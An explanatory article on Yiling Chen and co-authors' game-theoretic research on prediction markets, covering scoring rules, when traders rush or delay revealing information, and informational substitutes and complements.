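# Yiling Chen on Informational Substitutes and Complements in Information Aggregation

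## How a prediction market pays traders, and why timing matters

A prediction market is a market set up to produce a forecast. Participants usually trade a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, and the price serves as the group's estimate of the event's probability. A company might open one on whether a product will ship on time and invite its staff to trade, hoping the price will come to reflect what each of them has noticed. How soon that happens depends on whether people with information prefer to trade on it now or later, which is a question for game theory.

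Yiling Chen is the Gordon McKay Professor of Computer Science at Harvard, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Yiling Chen* page. She worked on this question with Xi Alice Gao (then at Harvard) and Jie Zhang (then at Aarhus University), and later with Bo Waggoner, whose Harvard doctorate she supervised. The main results are in Gao, Zhang and Chen's 2013 conference paper, *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, and Chen and Waggoner's *Informational Substitutes* (2017), an updated version of a 2016 paper.

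### Paying one forecaster

A scoring rule is a formula for paying an expert for a forecast. The expert states the probability of a yes-or-no event, and once the outcome is known, whoever wanted the forecast pays her an amount that depends on the probability she stated and the outcome. The rule is *proper* if she expects to earn the most by stating the probability she believes, and *strictly proper* if she expects to earn less by stating any other.

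Many sensible-looking formulas fail this test. Suppose the payment equals the probability the expert gave to the outcome that occurred. An expert who believes 0.8 and says 0.8 expects 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If she says 1 instead, she expects 0.8, so she exaggerates. Paying the *logarithm* of that probability removes her incentive to exaggerate. With true belief q and report r, her expected score is q log r + (1 − q) log(1 − r). Its derivative with respect to r, q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r), is zero only at r = q, where the score is highest. (Logarithms of probabilities are negative, but the buyer can add a constant without changing anyone's incentives.) The logarithmic rule is one of many strictly proper rules. They all rely on the expert caring about her expected payment and being indifferent to risk.

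### Sharing one forecast among many traders

With several experts, separate payments leave the buyer with a pile of numbers to reconcile. They also leave the buyer paying several times for the same information, as Waggoner (2016), in *Acquiring and Aggregating Information from Strategic Sources*, points out. The market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson invented, deals with both problems. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes it as a scoring rule with one public report that anyone may change. A trader who replaces the old forecast with a new one receives the score of the new forecast and pays the score of the old one, once the outcome is in:

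profit = score(new forecast, outcome) − score(old forecast, outcome).

A trader sees a forecast of 0.5 but believes the event's probability is 0.8. If she moves the forecast to 0.8, her payoff is log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.678 if the event happens and log₂(0.2/0.5) = −1.322 if it does not. Her expected profit is 0.8 × 0.678 − 0.2 × 1.322 = 0.278. Her possible loss is about twice her possible gain, but she expects to win four times out of five. Moving the forecast only to 0.7 would reduce her expected profit to 0.241, and moving it to 0.9 would reduce it to 0.214.

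A trader who trades only once does best, on average, by reporting her true beliefs. She cannot affect the old score she has to pay, and the score she receives comes from an ordinary proper scoring rule. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) identifies her expected profit with relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only when she agrees with the market, so a trader whose information leads her to a different forecast expects to profit by reporting it.

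The payments also telescope. Suppose a second trader moves the forecast from 0.8 down to 0.6, and the event then happens. The first trader receives 0.678 and the second loses 0.415. Their combined payment is 0.263, or log₂(0.6/0.5), the same as for a single move from 0.5 to 0.6. The score of the intermediate forecast cancels because one trader pays it and the other receives it. No matter how many people trade, the total that the market maker (in practice a program funded by a sponsor) pays depends only on the opening and closing forecasts. From an opening forecast of 0.5, that total is at most log₂(1/0.5) = 1. For n outcomes that start out equally likely, *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) gives the bound as b log n, where b is a multiplier the sponsor picks to set the stakes.

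The sponsor's money also gives rational people a reason to trade. If traders could win only from one another, each would have to consider what the other side knew, and by the no-trade theorem nobody would accept a bet. A subsidy makes trading worthwhile even for a lone trader. Working markets usually implement the scores through ordinary contracts. Buying the $1 contract until its price reaches 0.8 has the same effect as reporting 0.8.

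### What changes when someone trades twice

The argument for honest reporting depends on the trader being unable to influence the old score. If she can trade again, she can influence it, because the forecast she finds on her return depends on what other traders did after seeing her earlier report.

The smallest market with this feature has two traders and three turns. Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again, and both know the order in advance. If the forecast starts at p₀ and the three trades move it to p₁, p₂ and p₃, Bob earns score(p₂) − score(p₁), and Alice earns score(p₁) − score(p₀) plus score(p₃) − score(p₂). According to *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues, 2020), Alice can be truthful on her first turn, withhold what she knows, or make a prediction she knows is false. She can also reveal only part of her information.

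A small example shows why silence can pay. Alice and Bob each see a different fair coin, and the event is that both coins land heads, so the forecast opens at 0.25. If Alice is truthful, she moves it to 0.5 on heads and to 0 on tails. Bob then adds his coin, which settles the matter and leaves her nothing to do on her second turn. If she leaves the forecast alone, and Bob reads nothing into that, the roles swap. The expected profits, again in base-2 logarithms, are:

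| Alice's first turn | First trade | Bob's trade | Alice's last trade | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.311 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.311 |
| Silent | 0 | 0.311 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The two traders earn a total of 0.811 either way, because the forecast starts and ends in the same places. Alice can affect only how they split it, and here the trader who adds the last piece of information gets the larger share. If both had seen the same coin and Alice had stayed silent, Bob would have earned the whole profit.

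The same arithmetic applies to bluffing. Suppose the trader who believes 0.8 finds the forecast at 0.5 and pushes it down to 0.2. She expects to lose 0.922. If nobody moves the forecast before her next turn, she can then move it from 0.2 to 0.8 and expect to gain 1.2. Her net expected gain is 0.278, the same as if she had reported honestly at the start. If Bob takes the 0.2 seriously and loses money by trading on it, her expected profit rises by the amount of his expected loss.

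A trader has no reason to mislead anyone on her final turn. She can no longer affect her earlier profits or gain from later trades, and her last payment is a proper score minus a number she cannot change. So each trader reports truthfully on her last turn, whatever she did before. Chen and Waggoner prove this for every equilibrium of the market and describe it as well known. If traders can read one another's reports, all the private information reaches the forecast by the close, and the remaining question is when it does.

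Many uses require an accurate forecast before the market closes. Chen and Pennock give the example of seasonal influenza, where doctors, pharmacists, laboratory staff and the sick all have some of the relevant information, and where prevention and treatment both depend on an early forecast. Until the last trades come in, the market price may leave out most of what the traders know, or a trader may have deliberately pushed it in the wrong direction.

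### What traders know about each other's information

Whether Alice gains by waiting depends on how her information relates to Bob's, so the model must specify that relation. A *signal* is a piece of private information, modelled as a random variable correlated with the event, such as the result of a coin flip or a barometer reading. The *information structure* is the joint probability distribution of the event and everyone's signals. Every trader knows this distribution and the value of her own signal. This is a strong assumption, because it means that although Bob does not know what Alice saw, he knows exactly what she might have seen, how likely each possibility was, and what it would imply about the event.

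Signals are *independent* if knowing one gives a trader no information about the others before the outcome is known, meaning that Pr(a, b) = Pr(a) Pr(b) for every pair of values a and b. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with traders who each watch a separate coin flip, where the event is that more than a third of the flips come up heads. With three fair coins, that means at least two heads. A trader who sees heads raises her probability of the event from 0.5 to 0.75 but learns nothing about the other two coins. Votes in an election are a more realistic example, if voters decide separately. In examples like these, the signals help produce the outcome.

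Signals are *conditionally independent* if they carry no further information about one another once the outcome is known: Pr(a, b | outcome) = Pr(a | outcome) Pr(b | outcome). Noisy readings of a single fact, which comes first and produces the signals, are an example. Chen and colleagues imagine customers who have bought items from one batch of a product. An item breaks in its first month with probability 0.01 if the maker used good materials and 0.1 if the maker used poor ones, and the market has to forecast which the maker used. Once the materials are known, learning that one customer's item broke doesn't change the chance that another's will. But if the materials are unknown, and good and poor are equally likely, a customer whose item breaks should raise her estimate of the chance that a second customer's item breaks from 5.5% to about 9.2%, since her own breakage points to a bad batch.

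Chen and colleagues prove that informative signals about a yes-or-no event cannot satisfy both conditions. In the three-coin example, the signals are independent beforehand but become tightly linked if traders learn that the event did not happen, because a trader who saw heads can then work out that both of the other coins landed tails. Plenty of information satisfies neither condition, such as that of two analysts who have read some of the same reports and each made some calls of their own. The information structure determines whether traders hurry or hold back, and Chen and Waggoner explain this in terms of whether the signals are substitutes or complements.

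### What counts as a solution

The papers predict behaviour in such a market by finding a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which consists of a plan and a set of beliefs for each trader. The plan specifies an action for every situation the trader could face, including those that should never come up, and each action must be the best available given her beliefs and the others' plans. Her beliefs must follow from her signal and those plans by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. The rule does not apply when Alice makes a report that her plan never produces, so the equilibrium must also specify what Bob would then believe about her signal.

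The requirement that plans be optimal in *every* situation rules out empty threats. Under a weaker equilibrium, Bob could deter Alice from some first move by threatening to reveal nothing if she made it. Anunrojwong and colleagues point out that this threat is not credible, because once Alice has made the move, Bob still does best by reporting what he believes. Bob's only trade and Alice's last trade both truthfully report their beliefs, so Gao and colleagues can describe an entire equilibrium of the three-turn market by specifying how Alice trades on her first turn and what Bob infers from each forecast she might make then.

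Equilibrium also limits bluffing. Bob knows Alice's plan, though not her signal, so if she always reported the reverse of what she believed, he would reverse it back. She therefore has to bluff at random. Even then, her forecast must equal the probability of the event given what her report reveals. Otherwise Bob could profit by correcting it, without using his own signal. So she can report 0.2 while believing 0.8 only if she also reports 0.2 in enough other cases to make it right on average.

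The last technical condition, *distinguishability*, ensures that traders can infer a signal from a truthful report. Suppose traders are forecasting whether exactly one of two fair coins landed heads, and Alice has seen one of the coins. Her honest forecast is 0.5 whichever way it fell, so Bob learns nothing from it, even though the two coins together determine the answer. Chen and Waggoner exclude such cases by requiring that, for any group of signals, different values always lead to different probabilities for the event. Gao and colleagues' condition is somewhat stronger because it must also hold under any belief about another trader's signal, and they concede that it may be a nontrivial restriction.

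The three-coin example fails the condition, because heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads both leave the probability at 0.5. Such ties come from the example's symmetry, and they would break if the outcome depended slightly more on one coin than on another, with some noise added. Chen and Waggoner think it may be possible to relax the condition, but their main theorems about markets assume it.

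## How to test whether pieces of information are substitutes or complements

Two goods are substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, as with tea and coffee, and complements if having one makes the other more valuable, as with a torch and batteries. Chen and Waggoner apply this idea to information. For a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella, checking a barometer and looking at the clouds are substitutes, because doing one makes the other less useful. Temperature and dew point are complements. Neither predicts rain well alone, but rain is likely when the two are close together, so knowing one makes the other more useful.

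The value of information depends on the decision it will be used for, so the test starts from a particular decision. For a commuter choosing how warmly to dress, temperature and dew point are substitutes, because either gives her a fair idea of how the air will feel. They may not be substitutes for a different decision.

### The test

Let u(d, e) be the payoff from decision d when the event turns out as e. Someone who sees signal A, updates her beliefs and then makes the best decision can expect

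V(A) = E[ max over d of E[u(d, e) | A = a] ],

where the outer average runs over the values the signal might take. This is the value of the signal. Write V(⊥) for the value of deciding with no signal, and A∨B for seeing both A and B. The amount B adds for someone who already has A is V(A∨B) − V(A). It is never negative, because she can always ignore B.

The test compares what B adds at two levels of knowledge. Let A be a signal or group of signals, and let A′ carry less information than A. The signals are substitutes if

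V(A′∨B) − V(A′) ≥ V(A∨B) − V(A)

for every allowed choice of A, A′ and B, and complements if the inequality always runs the other way. (If A and B are groups that share some signals, A′ must include the shared ones.) They are *strict* substitutes or complements if the two sides differ whenever A′ is really less than A and neither A nor B contains the other.

Suppose someone earns one point for correctly guessing how a fair coin landed, and two witnesses saw it land. Without hearing from either witness, she expects 0.5 points, and after hearing from one or both she expects 1. The first witness adds 0.5 and the second adds nothing, so the witnesses are substitutes. Now suppose there are two fair coins, each witness saw a different one, and she has to guess whether they landed on different sides. The first witness adds nothing and the second adds 0.5, so the witnesses are complements. Computer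 scientists call this relation *exclusive or*, or XOR, and it is the standard example of complements.

Chen and Waggoner define three strengths of both properties, according to what A′ may be:

| Strength | What A′ may be | Example, if A is a barometer reading |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Some of the whole signals in A, or none | The exact reading, or nothing |
| Moderate | Any deterministic summary of A | Whether the reading is above 30 |
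| Strong | Any noisy version of A | The reading plus random error |

The strong condition implies the moderate one, which implies the weak one. For two signals, the weak test for substitutes is one inequality, V(A) + V(B) ≥ V(A∨B) + V(⊥). For more signals, Anunrojwong (2018), in *Structure and Design of Informational Substitutes*, an undergraduate thesis that Chen supervised, uses an equivalent form in which the inequality must hold for every pair of signals, given every subset of the rest. Ten signals require 11,520 checks. Testing pairs in isolation isn't enough. If the event is that an odd number of three fair coins landed heads, no pair of coins is informative, but each coin reveals whether the event happened to someone who has seen the other two.

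### Why whole signals are not enough

The weak test can give a misleading answer when a signal has parts. Chen and Waggoner show this with an event made of two independent fair bits, a copied bit and a split bit. Alice and Bob each hold a copy of the copied bit. Each also holds another random bit, and the split bit equals 1 exactly when those two bits differ. Someone has to guess both the copied bit and the split bit, and earns 1.2 points for getting the copied bit right and 1 point for getting the split bit right.

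She expects 1.1 points with no signals, 1.7 with one person's signal, and 2.2 with both. (For a prize of 1 + ε on the copied bit, the values are 1 + ε/2, 1.5 + ε and 2 + ε; the paper's printed values contain a slip.) The first signal adds 0.6 and the second adds 0.5, so the signals are weak substitutes. But if she has learned only Alice's copied bit, Bob's signal adds nothing, because his half of the split bit is useless without Alice's. Once she has the rest of Alice's signal, Bob's adds 0.5. The signals are not moderate substitutes, because Bob's signal becomes more valuable when she has more information.

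If the extra 0.2 points go to the split bit instead, the signals become weak complements, because the first adds 0.5 points and the second adds 0.6. This pair also fails the moderate test. Bob's signal is worth 1.1 points to someone who knows only Alice's half of the split bit, but 0.6 to someone who also knows her copied bit.

So under the weak definitions, a small change in the prizes turns substitutes into complements or the reverse, and anyone who can withhold part of a signal can choose which it is. Traders can withhold part of a signal and can also add noise to what they reveal, so the results about markets use the strong definitions.

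### Turning a decision into a curve

A signal affects a decision only by changing beliefs. Let G(q) be the expected payoff of someone who believes the event has probability q and decides optimally. For guessing a coin flip, G(q) is the larger of q and 1 − q. The expected payoff of each fixed decision is a straight line in q, and G equals the highest of these lines at each q. G is therefore convex, meaning that a chord between two points on its curve never falls below the curve. The value of a signal is the average of G over the beliefs the signal might produce.

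Any decision problem can also become a proper scoring rule. A person reports a belief, and their score is the payoff from the best decision for that belief. Misreporting can't raise their expected score because it can't lead to a better decision given what they believe. Conversely, every convex G comes from some proper scoring rule. Two common rules for a yes-or-no event are the logarithmic score, with G(q) = q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q), and the quadratic score, with G(q) = q² + (1 − q)².

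This gives two equivalent ways to read the test. One treats −G as a measure of uncertainty. Under the logarithmic score, −G is Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, and its unit is bits when the logarithms are base 2. The value B adds is the expected drop in uncertainty from learning B, and signals are substitutes if that drop shrinks as more becomes known.

The other reading uses the *Bregman divergence*, a measure of how far apart two beliefs are:

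D(p, q) = G(p) − [G(q) + G′(q)(p − q)].

The divergence between p and q is the height of the curve at p above the tangent line drawn at q. A forecaster who believes p expects to lose this much of her score by reporting q instead. The value B adds is the average divergence between the belief after seeing B and the belief before. The tangent term drops out of that average because a rational person's expected future belief equals her current one. Signals are substitutes if B moves beliefs less, on average, the more someone already knows. The divergence is relative entropy for the logarithmic score and squared distance for the quadratic score.

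### Two noisy readings

Suppose two instruments each report a yes-or-no event correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. If the event starts at 50%, one reading moves the belief to 0.8 or 0.2. Under the logarithmic score, uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.722, so the reading is worth 0.278 bits. A second reading agrees with the first 68% of the time, and agreement strengthens a belief of 0.8 to 0.94. When the readings disagree, they cancel and the belief returns to 0.5. Average uncertainty falls to 0.539 bits, so the second reading adds 0.182 bits.

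Changing the starting probability and the score gives:

| Starting probability | Score | First reading | Second reading adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Logarithmic | 0.278 | 0.182 |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 0.180 | 0.085 |
| 0.9 | Logarithmic | 0.105 | 0.085 |
| 0.9 | Quadratic | 0.030 | 0.038 |

In the last row, the readings are complements. Chen and Waggoner use this case to show that independent errors do not guarantee substitutes. When the event's initial probability is 0.9, one contrary reading lowers the belief only to 0.69, but two lower it to 0.36. Much of the benefit comes from that rare large change, which requires both readings. Under the logarithmic score, the second reading is still worth less than the first.

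These figures are averages over what the first reading might show. In the third row, a contrary first reading raises the value of the second from 0.105 to 0.239 bits, while a confirming one lowers it to 0.031. These readings therefore fail a stricter test from Chen and Waggoner, who call signals *pointwise* weak substitutes if no particular observation raises the value of another signal.

### Families of signals that pass

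Under the logarithmic score, conditionally independent signals are always strong substitutes. What B adds for someone who knows A′ is

H(B | A′) − H(B | event, A′),

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains about X once Y is known. The second term is B's own noise. Given the event, A′ says nothing further about B, so this term stays the same when A replaces A′. The first term is how hard B is to predict, and it can only fall when A replaces A′, because A is more informative. The difference therefore shrinks. (Chen and Waggoner's printed proof has two reversed signs, which cancel.)

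Anunrojwong studies an unknown Gaussian quantity and readings of it with independent Gaussian errors. The readings are weak substitutes under the logarithmic score. The analysis also covers a family of scores in which an honest forecast with density p has expected score ∫p(x)^α dx. Under these scores, the readings are weak substitutes for α between 1 and 3, which includes the quadratic score (α = 2), and weak complements for α of 3 or more.

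This is because each reading adds a fixed amount to the forecast's precision, which is one divided by its variance. The forecast's value is proportional to precision raised to the power (α − 1)/2. If the starting precision is 1 and each reading adds 1, then at α = 2 the value goes from 1 to 1.41 to 1.73, so the gains shrink. At α = 5 it goes from 1 to 4 to 9, so the gains grow. The quadratic score causes no trouble here because a Gaussian reading reduces the variance by the same amount whatever it shows. In the yes-or-no case, a contrary reading can leave the forecaster less certain.

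Independent signals tend to be complements. Chen and Waggoner prove that they are strong complements whenever the divergence is *jointly convex*, meaning that if several pairs of beliefs are averaged, the divergence of the averaged pair is never above the average of the pairs' divergences. Someone who knows only A′ has one belief before she learns B and another after. If she knew A in full, that pair of beliefs would split into several more precise pairs that average back to it. Because the signals are independent, learning B does not change the weights in that average. Joint convexity then implies that B moves beliefs at least as far, on average, for someone who knows A as for someone who knows only A′. The logarithmic and quadratic scores both have jointly convex divergences.

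Independent signals can be substitutes when rewards don't follow the logarithmic score. Suppose someone can pay $0.75 for a contract that pays $1 if at least one of two fair coins lands heads. The probability of that is 0.75, so with no information she expects no profit. Seeing one coin is worth $0.125, because half the time it shows heads and she can buy the contract for a certain profit of $0.25. Seeing both is worth $0.1875, so the second coin adds only $0.0625. Under the logarithmic score, the second coin is worth more than the first, as in the earlier two-coin market.

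### Requiring the same answer in every decision

An earlier definition avoids this dependence on the decision. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2010), in *When Are Signals Complements or Substitutes?*, call two signals substitutes only if they pass the weak test in every decision problem, and likewise for complements. They reduce the question to comparing two lotteries. The first reveals either signal A or signal B, and the second reveals both or neither, with equal probability in each case. The signals are substitutes if the first lottery is at least as valuable in every decision, and complements if the second is.

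They find exactly which pairs of signals are substitutes when the event is yes-or-no and each signal has two possible values and is informative alone. Two signals are substitutes only if, after seeing the strongest single piece of evidence for the event or the strongest against it, the other signal adds nothing. Such pairs are rare, and an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can stop a pair from being substitutes.

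Complements require what they call "meaning reversal": two observations that each make an outcome more likely must, together, make it no more likely than it was at the start. Suppose the event starts at 50%. The table gives the chance of each combination of two signals, either of which may be high or low:

| | Both high | Only the first high | Only the second high | Both low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
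| If the event happens | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| If it does not | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

One high signal raises the probability to 0.56, but two lower it to 0.33. These signals are complements in every decision, and would remain so if the numbers changed slightly.

A signal that is useless alone complements any other signal. Börgers and colleagues give the example of a weather forecast and information about the forecaster's skill. But if knowing the forecaster's skill gives even a slight hint about the weather, the two are no longer complements. Someone almost indifferent between two actions could use the hint alone, but might find the forecast so decisive that the forecaster's skill no longer mattered.

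Chen and Waggoner object to this approach for two reasons. First, whether signals are substitutes or complements depends on the decision for most pairs, as it does for temperature and dew point. The share prices of two technology companies may be substitutes for someone considering a technology index fund, and complements for someone choosing between the two companies. Börgers and colleagues themselves acknowledge that many pairs are neither substitutes nor complements under their definition. Second, comparing only whole signals misses their internal structure, as the copied and split bits show.

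Chen and Waggoner's definition covers more cases than Börgers and colleagues', but a change in either the payoffs or the starting probability can reverse its classification, as the two noisy readings show. Börgers and colleagues' classification does not depend on the starting probabilities, as long as every outcome is possible. Chen and Waggoner reply that nobody expects two goods to be substitutes for every buyer, and that broad families of signals still meet their definition for broad classes of decisions.

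They also ask which signals are *universal*, meaning that they pass the test in every decision. Universal substitutes must be largely redundant. Most other candidates fail when no single signal could change the best action but two together could. For example, someone with 80% readings of a fair coin might be offered a contract that costs $0.90 and pays $1 if the coin landed heads. One reading never justifies buying it, but two favourable readings do, so only the second reading has value. A signal and a noisy copy of it still pass in such decisions, because the copy adds nothing for anyone who has the original.

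Universal complements are easier to find. Chen and Waggoner's example is the XOR of two independent bits that each equal 1 with the same probability, between 0.25 and 0.75. Anunrojwong proves that XOR gives universal weak complements for any two bits, even correlated ones. When binary signals fully determine the outcome and every combination of their values is possible, XOR and its opposite are the only cases of universal complements in which every signal matters.

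Chen and Waggoner present their XOR example as universal moderate complements, while Anunrojwong proves that universal moderate complements do not exist except when the outcome is constant. The results differ because the definition changed. Anunrojwong's thesis follows early versions of Chen and Waggoner's paper, which allowed both A and B to be partial facts about several signals at once, such as "both coins landed tails". XOR fails under that rule. The 2017 version requires A and B to be whole signals or groups of them, and lets only A′ be partial. A deterministic summary of a two-valued signal reveals either the whole signal or nothing, so for two such signals the moderate test is the same as the weak one, and XOR passes.

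The revision also affects a result about substitutes. Chen and Waggoner state that universal moderate substitutes must be completely redundant, meaning that any one signal leads to the same beliefs as all of them together. Under the revised definition, a two-valued signal and its noisy copy are a counterexample. They are moderate substitutes in every decision, but the copy leads to weaker beliefs than the original. The proof uses a partial fact about both signals, whether the copy matches the original, and only the older definition allows such facts.

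## How to predict when traders will reveal what they know

### The first two cases

By 2010, Chen and colleagues had proved that in markets using the logarithmic score, traders with conditionally independent signals reveal everything at their first opportunity, and that no other equilibrium exists. In the proof, Alice trades first, and Bob's expected profit is the remaining uncertainty about his signal, given what she has revealed, minus a noise term she can't affect. Alice minimizes his expected profit by revealing her whole signal, because that makes his signal as predictable as possible.

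They also considered a market in which Alice and Bob trade once each, and Alice chooses the order after seeing her signal. With conditionally independent signals, there is an equilibrium in which she goes first whatever her signal is, and with independent signals, there is one in which she always goes second.

In the usual three-turn market with independent signals, they could prove only that reporting honestly from the start is not an equilibrium. Suppose Alice and Bob each see a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1, and the event's probability is 0.1 + 0.5a + 0.3b, where a is Alice's flip and b is Bob's. The forecast opens at 0.5. Alice sees a = 1, so her honest forecast is 0.75, and Bob assumes her first forecast is honest. If she reports 0.25 instead, she expects to earn 0.792 less on that trade. (Profits in this section are in bits.) Bob then moves the forecast to 0.1 or 0.4, and she corrects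 it to 0.6 or 0.9, for an average gain of 0.939. Bluffing therefore earns her about 0.15 more than honesty.

A rational Bob would stop trusting her, and it was unclear what would happen then. Chen and colleagues found a bluffing equilibrium for the market on two coins both landing heads, but only by restricting Alice's first move to either reporting honestly or acting as if her coin had landed heads. With fair coins, when she sees tails, she pretends to have seen heads one time in three. The restriction matters because her "heads" forecast is 0.5, while the event's true probability after that forecast is only 0.375. If Alice could choose any forecast, she would not leave Bob that gap to profit from. It remained an open question whether the unrestricted market had any equilibrium.

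### Why traders with independent signals wait

Gao and colleagues answered this question in 2013, also for the logarithmic score. Alice's first trade affects only how she and Bob split a fixed total, so her best first trade is the one that leaves Bob the least to earn.

Bob's profit also depends on what he thinks Alice is doing, which makes her possible plans hard to compare. Gao and colleagues compare them as if Bob knew which one she was using. If plan 1 earns her more than plan 2 on that basis, plan 2 cannot be part of an equilibrium. Suppose Bob expects plan 2 and Alice switches to plan 1. Because his beliefs are now wrong, he earns no more than he would if he knew about the switch. Their total profit is fixed, so Alice earns at least as much as she would if he knew, which is more than plan 2 would earn her.

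With independent signals, this leaves one candidate, a plan in which Alice makes the same forecast whatever she sees. If her plan sometimes produced one forecast and sometimes another, she could replace some of each with a forecast halfway between them. That would reveal less and, because relative entropy is convex, lower Bob's expected profit. Her single forecast must equal the event's initial probability, so if the market opens there, she doesn't trade.

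To prove that this is an equilibrium, Gao and colleagues had to specify how Bob would respond to any unexpected forecast from Alice. In their construction, he adjusts the odds implied by her forecast for the evidence in his own signal, as he would if the two signals were conditionally independent, but he never goes beyond the probabilities that her possible signals could justify. In the example above, if Alice sees a = 1 and unexpectedly reports 0.75, she earns 0.197 over her two trades, compared with 0.214 if she waits.

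We can extend the result to more traders by working backwards from the close. If we treat everyone who trades between the last trader's final two turns as one trader in Bob's role, she faces the three-turn market, so she does nothing on the earlier of those two turns. We can then delete that turn and repeat the argument until only her last trade remains. The same reasoning applies to the trader who finishes just before her, and so on.

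Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol trade in that order, twice each. Bob reveals nothing until turn 5, and Carol reveals nothing until turn 6. Alice can reveal her signal on turn 1 or turn 4, because nobody else will trade on their information before she has finished. In the best equilibrium for the forecast, she reveals it on turn 1, and in the worst she waits, so the forecast does not move until turn 4.

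### When signals are neither kind

For signals that are neither independent nor conditionally independent, Gao and colleagues studied the three-turn market in which Alice's signal has two possible values. If an equilibrium exists, her first move follows one of three plans:

- She reports honestly.
- She reveals nothing.
- She always makes the same forecast after one signal, and after the other she randomises between that forecast and her honest one.

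They also give a condition that guarantees an honest equilibrium. For each signal, Alice's expected payoff must fall steadily as her first forecast moves from the honest one towards the one the other signal would justify. Their example meets the condition. It has these probabilities, where a₀ and a₁ are Alice's possible signals, and b₀ and b₁ are Bob's:

| | a₀, b₀ | a₁, b₀ | a₀, b₁ | a₁, b₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
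| Event happens | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Event does not happen | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Alice's payoffs from honesty and silence follow from how much each signal reduces uncertainty about the event. In the coin example, the two signals together reduce it by 0.280 bits, which is the traders' total profit. Alice's signal alone reduces it by 0.189 and Bob's alone by 0.066. If she waits, he takes 0.066 and leaves her 0.214. The same calculation for both markets gives:

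| Market | Total profit | Alice reveals first | Alice waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent coins | 0.280 | 0.189 | 0.214 |
| Gao and colleagues' example | 0.172 | 0.112 | 0.092 |

Gao and colleagues' example is close to conditional independence. If the event happens, a₀ and b₀ occur together 33.3% of the time, compared with 34.6% if the signals were conditionally independent. If it doesn't, the figures are 36.4% and 37.2%. So we should expect Alice to reveal early, and we can learn little from the example about signals further from either kind of independence.

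### Rushing and delaying in general

Chen and Waggoner replaced independence with the substitutes and complements conditions, and allowed any strictly proper score instead of only the logarithmic one. In their *all-rush* equilibrium, each trader reveals everything before the next new trader arrives. If the order is Alice, Bob, Alice, Bob, Carol, then Alice reveals on turn 1, but Bob can wait until turn 4 because Carol doesn't arrive until turn 5. In an *all-delay* equilibrium, each trader reveals nothing until everyone whose last turn comes earlier has finished.

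They prove four theorems about distinguishable signals:

| If the signals are | Then |
|---|---|
| Strict, strong substitutes | Every Bayes–Nash equilibrium is all-rush, whatever the traders and trading order |
| Not strong substitutes | For some trading order, no perfect Bayesian equilibrium is all-rush |
| Strict, strong complements | Every perfect Bayesian equilibrium is all-delay, whatever the traders and trading order |
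| Not strong complements | For some traders and trading order, no perfect Bayesian equilibrium is all-delay |

Bayes–Nash equilibrium is a weaker requirement than perfect Bayesian equilibrium because it allows empty threats. A result about every Bayes–Nash equilibrium is therefore stronger than one about every perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

The argument for rushing is that a trader's information loses value as others reveal theirs. If a trader holds something back until a later turn, more is known by then, so her signal adds less. She would earn more by revealing everything now and never trading again. Nothing anyone does afterwards can affect that profit, so threats cannot deter her, and the theorem therefore covers every Bayes–Nash equilibrium.

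The argument for delay is the reverse. A trader who reveals something early could instead wait and reveal it when it is worth more. But she gains from waiting only if the others go on to reveal their own signals, so she might not wait if they could threaten to stay silent. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules out such threats.

If signals are not strong substitutes, there is some signal A, a less informative version A′, and another signal B that adds less for someone who knows A′ than for someone who knows A. If Alice has A and Bob has B in the three-turn market, Alice can reveal A′ instead of A. This leaves Bob a smaller share of the fixed total, so full honesty is not an equilibrium.

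The corresponding argument for complements is sound when B adds more for someone who knows nothing than for someone who knows A. Alice then leaves Bob less to gain by revealing A at once than by staying silent. But sometimes signals fail to be strong complements only because of a partial version of A. The printed proof has a gap in that case, because the inequality that fails compares partial revelation with full revelation, while the proof requires a comparison with silence.

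### Limits of the theorems

All four theorems assume that traders share a common prior, care only about expected profit and know the trading order in advance. Gao and colleagues think their results still suggest what happens if traders choose when to trade. With n turns and m traders, they expect traders to reveal no information in the first n − m turns if signals are independent. They add that the exact outcome would depend on how the market handles several trades submitted at once.

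The delay theorem also holds only if traders have different signals, although Chen and Waggoner's model allows them to have signals in common. If Alice and Bob know the same signals, Alice will trade on them immediately, because Bob would otherwise take the whole profit on his turn.

The distinguishability condition rules out the standard example of complements, the XOR of two fair bits, because honest forecasts in that case reveal nothing and the market stays at 0.5. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) avoids the problem by having traders announce their signals as well as their forecasts, which ordinary markets don't require.

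The second and fourth theorems hold for some trading order, but not necessarily for every one. For example, if everyone trades exactly once, everyone is honest whatever the signals, because no one has a later turn to wait for. Predicting behaviour in a particular market therefore requires checking its trading order as well as its signals.

The first and third theorems describe what any equilibrium must look like but do not prove that one exists. Chen and Waggoner say that Bayes–Nash equilibria are known to exist in markets with finitely many rounds, which is enough for the rushing result. The delay result concerns perfect Bayesian equilibria, and Gao and colleagues construct one for independent signals under the logarithmic score. Chen and Waggoner give no general construction for other complements.

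### Revealing part of a signal

Signals that are neither strong substitutes nor strong complements require a separate calculation. Anunrojwong and colleagues show that the equilibria of the three-turn market match those of a simpler game, which Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck introduced in 2018. In that game, Alice commits in advance to a rule for what she will reveal. She doesn't need to commit in the market because, as Gao and colleagues explained, Bob loses and she gains if he is wrong about her plan.

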